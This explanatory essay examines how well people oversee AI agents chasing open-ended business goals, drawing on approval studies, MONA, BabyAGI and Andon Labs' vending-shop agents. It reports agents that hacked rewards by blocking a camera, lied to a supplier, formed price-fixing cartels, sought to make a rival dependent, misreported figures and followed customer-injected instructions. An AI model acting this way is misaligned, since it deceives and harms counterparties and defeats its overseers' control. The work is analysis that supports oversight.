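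Clark's argument establishes only the direction of the incentive, and its size is often small for a person. The owner may value the partner's friendship, or be unsure that the firm ought to be the largest, and so have reason to listen to a refusal. Clark also shows why good intentions aren't enough. An agent that cares about everyone's welfare has no reason to harm the people who can stop it, but it can still gain by managing them so that they never stop it. An owner who sincerely wants the best for the region's customers, and is sure that a bigger firm will provide it, has the same incentive to manage the regulator.

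## Judge how well people check what they approve

When agents wait for approval, their owner can refuse, but this helps little if the owner doesn't look at the proposed actions. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well people check AI agents' work, and most found that people miss a great deal.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Instead of asking the user to approve each action, auto mode has a *classifier*, a separate AI check, block the actions it judges dangerous. To compare this with human approval, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the real command in one permission prompt with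 a clearly dangerous one, which never ran.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People refused only six commands that the classifier let through, so the two together would have stopped 943.

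Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, as it did in its February study of agent autonomy. The setting was also artificial because the testers had no code of their own to lose, and developers guarding their own work may be more careful. The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, according to Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In that post, the company warned against using the classifier to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

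For the wholesaler, the bigger limitation is that each swapped command was dangerous by itself. The experiment doesn't show whether anybody would notice a gradual build-up, such as the ninth purchase of a rival, but people who miss an obviously dangerous command probably wouldn't notice that either.

### Single permissions and whole plans

Anthropic reports that in everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company suspects that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The experiment makes that plausible, but the 97% approval rate alone isn't enough to show it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous.

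Permission prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. A prompt may show a short command that starts a script, and approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Similarly, the prompt "Send this email to supplier B?" doesn't show that sending the email would commit the firm to $360,000 of purchases.

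A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work in terms of what the user asked for. So people probably still exercise judgment when they review plans. But they may reject a plan for reasons other than safety, such as a forgotten requirement, a change of mind or a preference for a cheaper method. The wholesaler's owner might reject a negotiation plan because its demands on suppliers are too modest, and the next plan would then gain the firm more power.

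People also struggle to spot bad plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for everyday jobs such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Three of its six plans had flaws. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task. People who could edit the plans lowered the average quality of each of the three perfect ones from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

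In one task, checking each step raised the share of correct results from about 5% to over 20%. The plan in that task was right, but the assistant tended to pick a trip that didn't match the request. Across all six tasks, though, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results. The participants were paid online workers with little at stake, so an owner spending real money might do better.

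### Five dangerous steps in a row

A person who misses one dangerous step may still catch a later one. If someone stops each dangerous step with probability p, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of stopping at least one of n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For five steps at 13.6%, that is 1 − 0.864^5, or 52%. At 5% it is 23%.

| Chance of stopping each step | At least one of five, if misses are independent | At least one of five, if the same people always miss |
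|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 61% | 17% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 52% | 13.6% |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 23% | 5% |

If each step depends on the one before, as the purchases depend on the loan, one refusal is enough to stop the sequence. But if each step does its own damage, people who refuse each step 13.6% of the time will approve an average of 4.3 of the five.

The last column assumes the opposite extreme from independence, in which 13.6% of people read every prompt and the rest read none. The average catch rate is the same, but the people who read none would miss four more dangerous steps too. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show which column is closer to the truth.

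In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write programs with an agent that sometimes introduced a mistake that the available tests didn't catch. The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but found and fixed just 28 of 71 hidden mistakes. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Nearly every participant faced two hidden mistakes. The published totals imply that six people caught both, 16 caught one and 13 caught neither. If misses were independent, the split would be about five, 17 and 13, so they look close to independent. But participants saw their first-round results before the second round, which may have made those who had missed a mistake more careful. They also didn't have to click through 50 prompts first, the point at which Anthropic's testers all became worse at once.

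People caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that directly followed a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people look harder only briefly. If so, a sequence in which every task goes smoothly, as the wholesaler's six easily could, gets the least attention.

### Checkers outside programming

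Results were similar for shopping and browsing. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people who used websites themselves with people who supervised an agent using them. The websites contained *dark patterns*, designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box ticked in advance. Supervisors avoided ten of the 16 designs more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. They avoided ticked boxes and similar defaults 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone.

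Yet the supervisors noticed fewer of the designs. They did well mostly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They almost always checked when the agent asked, for example before placing an order, but otherwise tended to accept its choices. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. An owner who approves one of three rivals on an agent's shortlist may likewise never think about the companies that aren't on it.

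Experts who can examine the evidence for themselves do much better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them, and 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Skill also mattered in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where beginners caught 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers caught 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

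So it helps to ask whether the person who approves a task could have done it themselves. The wholesaler's owner has probably negotiated with suppliers for years and would notice a bad delivery clause, but may have no idea whether the repricing software works.

### How many agents one person can oversee

Management researchers use the term *span of control* for the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, applies it to the number of agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The right number depends on the work and on how serious a mistake would be.

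A simple limit follows from time alone. If an agent works for t minutes and a person needs c minutes to check the result, one person can keep up with at most

(t + c) / c

agents. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. These times cover the whole task, but they can serve as rough figures for a careful and a quick check. With agents that work for an hour, someone doing quick checks can keep up with 11 agents, and someone doing careful ones with six. If the agents finish in ten minutes, the careful checker can't quite keep up with two.

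Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at a research organisation for *ParallelPilot*, most of whom ran two to four programming agents at once. Reading everything isn't realistic even with one agent, because in measurements they cite, agents wrote six to nine times as fast as an adult reads. They also built a planning tool and dashboard for supervising several agents. In a test with 16 developers, it raised the number of finished tasks by 63%, but the developers didn't feel significantly more in control. A dashboard shows which agent is waiting, but the person still has to judge its work.

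Asking a person to approve actions more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safety check that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "Approve". As a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, suppose a reviewer who sees few prompts catches 17% of dangerous actions and one who sees hundreds catches 5%. The check that refers five actions a day is then safer if it refers more than about 29% of the dangerous actions, even if the other check refers all of them, because 0.29 × 17% is about 5%.

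Requests from several agents also compete for a person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two agents that pause at the same moment to ask the same person a question. If one of them could have found the answer itself, its question delays the other unnecessarily. Before adding a seventh agent, the wholesaler's owner might check which questions the first six could have answered from the firm's own files.

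### When the approver looks further ahead than the agent

Approval can catch mistakes and also supply foresight that the agent lacks. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a training method on this idea. The method concerns the scores an agent receives in training, not a user's yes or no at work.

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to get more. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Some reward hacks take several steps, with an early action setting up a later payoff, and these can be hard for people to detect. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the agent's reason to set them up:

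- *Ordinary training* teaches the agent to maximise this step's reward plus the rewards of all later steps.
- *MONA* teaches it to maximise this step's reward plus an approval score, in which an overseer estimates how useful the step will be later.

The agent still learns to take steps that pay off later, but only those whose usefulness the overseer can see in advance. The researchers compared the methods in three small settings, giving both the same rewards:

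| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but very easy tests, and bad programs that passed them | Lower rewards in training, but better programs on separate, thorough tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text | Summaries that hid the nationality in their tone | Decisions about as good as possible without the nationality |
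| Push a box into a hole while a camera watches, and stop when the camera sees it | An agent that blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | An agent that pushed in one box |

In the invented loan data, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. Another AI penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent almost never triggered a penalty, but its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh applicant but expressed doubts about the same income and expenses for an otherwise identical English applicant.

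These are toy settings, and the first two have only two steps each. The method is also easy to break: when the researchers based the approval score on the outcome of the loan decision, which a fixed copy of the model made, the hidden signals came back. The approver therefore has to judge whether a step looks good before seeing its outcome. This also keeps the agent from learning excellent strategies that the overseer can't recognise as excellent, and the researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems.

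With MONA, the approver does the long-range planning. In the earn-or-expand model, an agent that cares only about its own task always earns. But suppose ten more tasks will follow and the owner scores expansion by the extra output it will bring later. Expanding then scores 62.5 and earning scores 25, so the agent expands, although it still has no interest in any later task. MONA would make agents less likely to pursue a scheme the owner doesn't understand, but it would do nothing to stop one the owner understands and likes.

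### Advice shaped to win acceptance

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent can still gain by making an action look more useful than it is, since the approval score is part of its reward. Drexler described the same problem for AI advisers in 2019. An adviser rewarded for results has a reason to make sure the client takes its advice, so it may distort the costs and risks.

For example, an agent could show the wholesaler's owner one of two versions of a purchase plan. The honest version is worth $10,000 to the firm if the owner accepts it, and there is a 60% chance of that. The other version hides some risks and is worth only $8,000 if accepted, but there is a 90% chance that the owner will accept it.

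- Judged by expected results, the honest version is worth 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000 and the misleading one 0.9 × $8,000 = $7,200.
- Judged by results *if the owner accepts*, they are worth $10,000 and $8,000.

Drexler proposed training advisers on the second measure. It leaves out the probability that the client accepts the advice, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. But he expected competition to work against this, because developers who depend on demand for their systems have a reason to make the advice appealing.

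An adviser can persuade people without being manipulative. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI cited a source that seemed to support its answer, the physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. An owner reading a well-referenced case for buying a rival should probably open the one or two sources the price depends on, or have the accountant do it.

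### What approval lets through

Careful review lets a principal block steps they don't want, but a principal who wants power will approve the steps towards it. Suppose the owner reads every prompt, understands every plan and can't be manipulated. Of the next 100 steps the agents propose, ten contain mistakes and 20 strengthen the firm's hold on its market. The owner stops the ten mistakes and approves the 20 steps, because strengthening that hold is what the agents are for. The firm then gains power faster than it would under a careless owner, who would lose money on the mistakes.

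Automated checks have the same limit when they take the user's wishes as their standard. Anthropic designed its classifier to check whether the user authorized an action, and most of the misses the company examined came from the classifier misreading what the user had agreed to. When Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, it counted serious harm only if the user hadn't explicitly asked for it, and found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That is a sensible way to judge whether an agent oversteps, but an agent that sends the ninth purchase offer on its owner's instructions isn't overstepping.

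*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends *role separation*, under which the person who oversees an AI system doesn't benefit from the output they approve. At the wholesaler, the owner could have the accountant approve purchases, which would restore some of the friction that staff who could refuse used to provide.

An employee may still adopt the firm's aims. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An accountant whose salary depends on the owner may likewise put the firm's interests first when reviewing a ninth purchase, especially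 if the paperwork is in order. A partner who can't be dismissed and would rather keep the firm small could more easily refuse.

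## Check whether a person or an AI chooses the next task

A partner who would refuse the ninth purchase can do so only if someone asks them about it. During the wholesaler's first week this is hardly an issue, because the owner picks every task and can show anyone the list. With automated re-tasking, an AI picks and starts the next task, so the ninth purchase could be well under way before a person hears about it.

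### A to-do list that refills itself

BabyAGI, which the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima published in spring 2023, is an early and very short program of this kind. Nakajima told Fast Company Middle East that it grew out of his own routine of doing the first thing on his list, adding tasks during the day, and reordering the list at night to decide what to do the next day.

The guide to the code, Nakajima's *babyagi* (2023), explains how the program automates this routine. A person sets an objective and, optionally, a first task. The program then does four things:

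1. It takes the first task off the list.
2. It sends the task and the objective to a language model, with stored results from earlier tasks as context, and gets a result back.
3. It saves that result in a database.
4. It asks the model for new tasks, given the objective, the latest result and the tasks already waiting, and then asks it to put the list in order.

After that it goes back to step 1. Step 4 is the re-tasking, and no person takes part in it.

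Each call to the model in this loop is bounded because it receives and returns a limited amount of text, then ends. But Nakajima describes the loop as infinite and warns users that running it continuously can use many paid model calls. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a version for a library of tools for building on language models, adds a rule that stops the loop when the task list is empty or the program reaches a set number of tasks.

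Whether the list ever empties depends on how many new tasks each finished one produces. Call the average m. If m is below 1, one starting task leads on average to

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

tasks in total. That is two tasks if m is 0.5, ten if m is 0.9 and 100 if m is 0.99. At $200 a task, the last case costs $20,000, although each task kept to its budget. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

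One of LangChain's examples shows that even a small job can refill the task list. The objective was to write a short weather report for San Francisco that day, with a limit of ten tasks. The first result was already a usable report (sunny, 70 degrees, light winds). The model then added eight more tasks, including a graph of the past week's weather, and the list soon had at least 12. The fifth and tenth tasks were both to find the average wind speed over the past month, but the answers were 3.2 and 2.7 metres per second. In another example, with a limit of three tasks, writing the report stayed last on the list until the program stopped.

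Those models were weak by today's standards, and a current model would probably just write the report. But the loop never checks whether the objective is already met, so it relies on the model to stop suggesting work.

### Four parts that keep it going

| Part | In BabyAGI | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting objective | The same text goes into every round | Finished tasks don't suggest further ones |
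| Carry-over | Stored results | Later tasks can't build on earlier ones |
| A chooser of tasks | The model adds tasks and reorders the list | A person has to choose, and may decline |
| No expiry | The loop is infinite | The run ends after a set number of tasks, whatever is left |

The wholesaler had three of these before any AI chose a task. "Stay the largest" was a lasting objective, the price map and the loan carried over from one task to the next, and nobody set a date to stop buying. The owner still chose the tasks. Handing that job to a planning program supplies the missing element, and the change can look minor to the people making it because only one job is different.

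An objective can also include a stopping point. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote a suggested instruction for a future agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The agent would have to gain a lot of resources and would choose hundreds of tasks along the way. But the instruction includes an amount and a rough date, so a program could check for both and stop, which it couldn't do if the instruction were only to "generate profits."

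### Whether the chooser can itself be bounded

After Drexler published his report in 2019, other researchers argued about exactly this part of the system. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted that developers could train many services to be bounded, but doubted that this would work for an *overseer*, the service that assigns work to the others. The argument goes roughly like this:

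1. Even with many good bounded services available, combining them to do something new is hard and takes a broad understanding of the world.
2. An overseer that can do this for any task needs to make complex plans, carry them out and monitor them.
3. Training it for that probably means rewarding it over arbitrarily long periods, so it won't be short-sighted in the way the other services are.
4. If it ends up with goals of its own, it already has the services it needs to pursue them.

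Shah replied that the overseer could consist of bounded services too. Ngo had expected this answer and thought the real question was how well a divided overseer would compete with a unified one. Shah agreed that a lot depends on how far the work can be split up. Ngo gave the essay itself as an example of work that is hard to split up, because writing it meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revising that impression. Ngo also saw a trade-off, because powerful services are harder to make safe individually and weak ones are harder to combine into something that can compete.

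BabyAGI is a small overseer of the kind Shah described. One call to the model adds tasks and another sorts them, and neither call would benefit from having money next week. But the program keeps working towards its objective for as long as someone pays the bill, because the objective and the stored results remain after each call ends. So an overseer built from bounded parts isn't necessarily bounded. Similarly, the actor and critic behave like an agent that wants reward only when they are combined.

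Shah's design is still easier to oversee. In BabyAGI the objective is a line of text that anyone can read and change, and the calls between the parts can leave a log. Shah suggested that people could monitor which services are called for each task and limit the information each service receives. Oversight is much harder if developers train a single model on the results of long plans, because its aim is then somewhere inside the model. Hadfield and Koh compare the instructions and rewards that shape an AI system to a contract, which can never cover every case. They conclude that even if an AI agent is optimising something, "we cannot be sure what".

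Shah is right about an overseer whose parts answer narrow questions that a person asks, such as which of three supplier quotes is cheapest after delivery. Ngo's worry applies when the objective persists, the parts share a memory and no person asks the questions. It applies most strongly to an overseer trained on long-run results.

They also disagreed about whether people would stay involved. Ngo expected companies to remove people for efficiency. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The company could then merge its AI systems into one that makes the decisions, and might well give that system a goal like "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

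Shah expected people to stay in charge of nearly all important decisions for a long time, much as drivers do when they use Google Maps. Drivers almost always follow the route, but they check that it doesn't take them down a closed road. Ngo answered that this amounts to an AI doing as it likes while a person stands ready to stop it, with the AI as chief executive and people as the board. Shah replied that boards have considerable control over chief executives.

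The map comparison works only when feedback is quick. A driver sees the barrier within minutes and loses little by turning round. The wholesaler's owner might learn only after a year that buying a rival was a mistake, and by then the planner would have issued hundreds of tasks that build on it. For decisions like that, the owner is more like a board member, whose control depends on what the reports contain and how often the board meets.

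### What leaves with the person

When the owner stops choosing tasks, the wait between tasks disappears, which can make a fast sequence many times faster. The owner also loses the chance to refuse each new task, but can still interrupt if someone is watching.

The owner's interpretation of the aim is also lost when an AI picks the tasks, which is easier to overlook. An owner who wants to stay the largest may not be willing to ruin a friend, sell below cost for a year or break a law to do it, but nobody writes down all of these limits. While the owner picks the tasks, they apply the unwritten limits without noticing, by never ordering certain things. Once an AI takes over, it fills the gaps with whatever its training and instructions suggest.

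An engineer at Anthropic asked the AI running a small snack shop to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. That AI's manager, also an AI, liked the idea, researched suppliers and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side later paying the other the difference from the market price. The manager cancelled the plan after a colleague told the agents that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts in onions. The aim of making money did not rule the contract out. A human shopkeeper would probably have questioned why a snack shop was trading in onions, even without knowing about the law.

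### A shop with no end date

That shop is one of the best-documented cases of an AI choosing its own next task for weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, reports that the company and its partner Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The published part of the model's instructions told it to generate profits by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but set no upper limit on profit.

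The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. So it had a lasting objective, carried information from one task to the next and could choose its own tasks. The published instructions gave no end date.

The agent didn't gain any power. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, which caused the shop's steepest loss. After a customer pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

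*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and added an AI manager named Seymour Cash. One AI now set another AI's goals, such as selling 100 items in a week. The shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But the manager granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop even more per sale than discounts. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of its manager.

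The manager also reinterpreted the shop's original goal of profit by setting the shopkeeper a target of $15,000 in revenue for the quarter. It still took profit into account by adding a rule against margins under 50%. It reported that the shop had earned $2,649.20 and still needed $12,287.25, which was $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the manager had the same blind spots as the shopkeeper because both ran on the same model.

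A more routine change had more effect. Anthropic instructed the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, and as a result it quoted higher prices and longer waits, both of which were more realistic. Likewise, the wholesaler's owner might benefit more from giving a planning program a fixed checklist than from having a second AI supervise it.

### Whether these shops sought power

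Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven such machines in the offices of several companies, with over 500 customers and more than $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs looked specifically for power-seeking and found the amount one would expect from a growing business, such as attempts to enter new markets and win more customers. It saw no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown, or try to collect sensitive information. In one deployment, two agents handled daily operations and a third acted as chief executive. Neither of the first two tried to bypass the third in months of work.

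This is reassuring about those agents, but it is weak evidence about competent ones. None of them made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. One ran a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would have cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. Agents that can't hold on to money are poorly placed to gather power. These agents also put pleasing customers ahead of profit, so the profit goal in their instructions didn't drive most of what they did.

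More capable models have since done much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Averaged over five runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

Some of the models that ran these shops better also behaved worse. Andon Labs' June 2026 post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, in its words "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also lied to a supplier about a lower quote from someone else. In another Andon Labs business simulation, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*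 reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, while a GPT model broke two. Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

These models' goal was a high balance at the end of a simulated year, and nobody had told them to control a supply chain. With most of the year left, control over a rival is worthwhile, just as expanding is in the earn-or-expand model when many tasks remain. These results are some of the more direct evidence that an AI choosing its own tasks towards a long-term goal will sometimes pick steps that gain power over others.

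This evidence still comes from a game. A model may treat a simulated rival differently from a real one, and many business games involve ruthlessness. The trend isn't steady either. Andon Labs writes that the behaviour had largely disappeared in Opus 4.8 but returned with Fable 5. In the real machines, a person still had to approve the final purchase, which stopped one agent from selling MacBooks for $5 each after someone copied an Andon Labs employee's profile.

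Andon Labs has since given agents more to do. Its San Francisco shop and its café each have a lead agent that assigns work to other agents, which handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026). Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says the arrangement has no human "decision-makers". When the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. The company remains the legal employer and guarantees the pay of the shop's staff.

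In August, the shop's agent, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written itself, and someone had to remind it. The dismissal may have been fair. But a rule won't do much to restrain an AI that chooses the next task if the AI writes the rule itself and then forgets it, and here a person again had to remember it.

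### Doing tasks and choosing them

Those failures of memory are a form of *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from its objective. Rauno Arike and colleagues measured it in 2025 by giving agents an explicit goal in a simulated trading job, then pressuring them towards competing goals. Their best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments, roughly the length of a novel), but every model they tested drifted to some degree. Drift became more likely as the model's working text grew longer, because the model increasingly copied the patterns in it. A sequence that runs for months produces far more than 100,000 tokens, although a designer can reduce the problem by starting each task with a fresh copy of the objective, as BabyAGI does.

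How much a firm can gain from letting AI choose the next task depends on how well AI chooses, which the usual measures of capability don't cover. For example, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks unaided, but somebody had given them those tasks.

TASTE, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, comes closer to measuring the ability to choose tasks. It checks whether a model prefers the same proposal as experts in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models are better than their predecessors at most things, so the ability to choose tasks seems not to have improved along with the ability to carry them out. But the test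 is small, and the experts may sometimes be wrong.

Ngo's condition for removing the chief executive is that they can no longer improve on the AI's advice. On this evidence, that condition isn't yet met for research. It may already be met for narrower choices with quick feedback, such as which product to restock. But firms don't always wait until an AI chooses as well as a person. A busy or bored owner may accept worse choices from an AI that can work all night.

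### Agents that start work unasked

Ordinary users now have personal agents that can, to a limited extent, choose their own next task. The OpenAI Dots agent that noticed a forgotten invoice is one example. Dots can also browse, send email and buy things through the accounts that a user connects. More than ten million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's competing product, Muse, within about six weeks, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

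In the invoice case, the agent chose the task and prepared the draft, and the user decided whether to send it. That is a sensible point for the user to decide, because a draft can be discarded without harm. But the agent still gains some influence, because a person who only approves drafts doesn't see what else the agent could have done. Similarly, the shoppers who supervised an agent tended to look only at the product it had picked.

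An agent like this lacks some of what makes a sequence open-ended. Each invoice it pays on time is a finished chore, and one household's chores don't usually build on each other. If the same product were connected to the wholesaler's bank, email and web shop, with "help us stay the largest" in its settings, it would have a lasting objective, and much from each task would carry over to the next. Someone judging the arrangement should therefore look at the settings and connected accounts, since the product's name is the same in both cases.

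### Three questions to ask of a real system

To learn what would make the planner stop, someone has to find the stopping condition in the program or its settings, since an answer like "it stops when it's done" may not match anything there. A quick trial is to give the planner a finite job, such as a price list for ten products, and count the tasks it issues after the list is complete. If it issues any, the planner has no working test for being finished.

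The wholesaler could also check what the system does when nobody answers, by ignoring the planner's messages for a day and then reading what it did. When Andon Labs's staff were once slow to handle refunds, which they did manually, the agent acting as chief executive kept running instead of waiting for them. It wrote about an "empire nuclear payment" crisis and created notes and tasks with no practical meaning.

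People other than the owner can change an AI's objective, because a language model chooses tasks on the basis of all the text it receives. In one of the vending deployments, a customer asked the agent to put scores for trust and business in every message, and it then seemed to work harder on those scores than on profit. At Anthropic, staff were voting on a name for the AI manager when an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had chosen a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. The AI shopkeeper accepted this claim, confused naming the manager with electing one, and announced that Mihir was now the chief executive. The people running the project had to take control back.

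At the wholesaler, every supplier who sends an email and every customer who fills in a form can reach the planner that chooses the next task. The owner can test whether these messages influence it by having a friendly supplier make a harmless request, such as asking that every weekly report mention its delivery times. If the next report mentions them, a less friendly supplier could also influence what the planner does next.

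*Would anyone notice if the objective drifted?* Andon Labs used several methods to catch problems in an operation of only seven vending machines. Its staff read most customer conversations, other AI models scanned short overlapping stretches of the agents' output for obvious problems, and another model later read longer stretches to find problems the first models had missed. Each agent also received a daily message prompting it to reflect on its goals. The company found that reminding an agent of its profit goal also helped keep it on course.

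A small firm can use a simpler check. Once a week, someone who didn't set up the planner takes a random sample of the tasks it issued, writes down what each was for without looking at the objective, and then compares those purposes with the objective. If 5% of the tasks serve some other purpose and the reviewer recognises each one they see, a sample of ten tasks has a 40% chance of exposing at least one, and a sample of 50 has a 92% chance. The reviewer shouldn't be another copy of the model that chooses the tasks, because it would probably find the same tasks reasonable. The sample won't reveal a planner that issues the ninth purchase because it serves the objective "stay the largest", so the reviewer should also keep a running count of purchases.

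## Limit the sequence as a whole

A reviewer who keeps a running count of purchases also needs to know the number at which the firm should stop buying. No task brief contains that number, so somebody has to set it for the whole sequence.

| Limit on the sequence | What the wholesaler could adopt | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| End date with a fresh decision to renew | Authority to approach rivals lapses on June 30 unless the partners vote for it again | The authority renews itself |
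| Total budget | $5,000 for all agent work this quarter | The budget refills from what the tasks earn |
| Ceiling on what the firm may hold | At most two rivals, and at most $100,000 in debts and purchase commitments | Another company holds the rest |
| Removal of unused access | A login closes after 30 days without use | An agent signs in once a month to keep it |
| Review by someone who didn't choose the tasks | A partner reads every brief of the quarter in one sitting | The reviewer's job depends on the owner |

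A total budget and a ceiling on commitments limit different things. The three-year supplier contract would barely count against a total budget, but all $360,000 of it would count against a ceiling on commitments. Only the budget would limit a planner that wastes $200 a day on pointless tasks.

Owners will probably accept closing unused logins more readily than the other four, since nobody loses anything they were using. If a later task needs one, the agent has to request it again, so the owner learns about the new use.

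### What a ceiling and an end date cost

In the earn-or-expand model, each task either earns or adds 25% of the firm's holdings. The best plan for ten tasks is to expand five times and earn five times, which produces 381 units.

Suppose the firm may not hold more than 200. Three expansions bring it from 100 to 195, and a fourth would bring it to 244. So the owner expands three times and then spends seven tasks earning about 49 units each, for a total output of 342. The ceiling reduces total output by 10% and the firm's final holdings by 36%. Output falls so little because late expansions add much more to holdings than to output. The fourth and fifth would have added 110 to the firm's holdings but only 40 to its total output.

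The output lost to a ceiling grows quickly with the length of the sequence. Over 20 tasks, the same ceiling keeps output to 830 units, compared with 3,553 without it. The owners with the longest plans therefore have the most reason to resist a ceiling, and they would also gain the most power without one.

An end date instead shortens the planner's horizon. If a mandate covers only five tasks, the planner has no reason to expand, because expanding once and earning four times produces 125 units, the same as earning five times. If the mandate renews automatically for five more tasks, the planner again has a ten-task sequence and expands five times.

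| Limit over ten tasks | Best plan | Total output | Holdings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Expand five times, earn five times | 381 | 305 |
| Ceiling of 200 | Expand three times, earn seven times | 342 | 195 |
| Two five-task mandates, with no expectation of renewal | Earn ten times | 250 | 100 |
| Two five-task mandates, with automatic renewal | Expand five times, earn five times | 381 | 305 |

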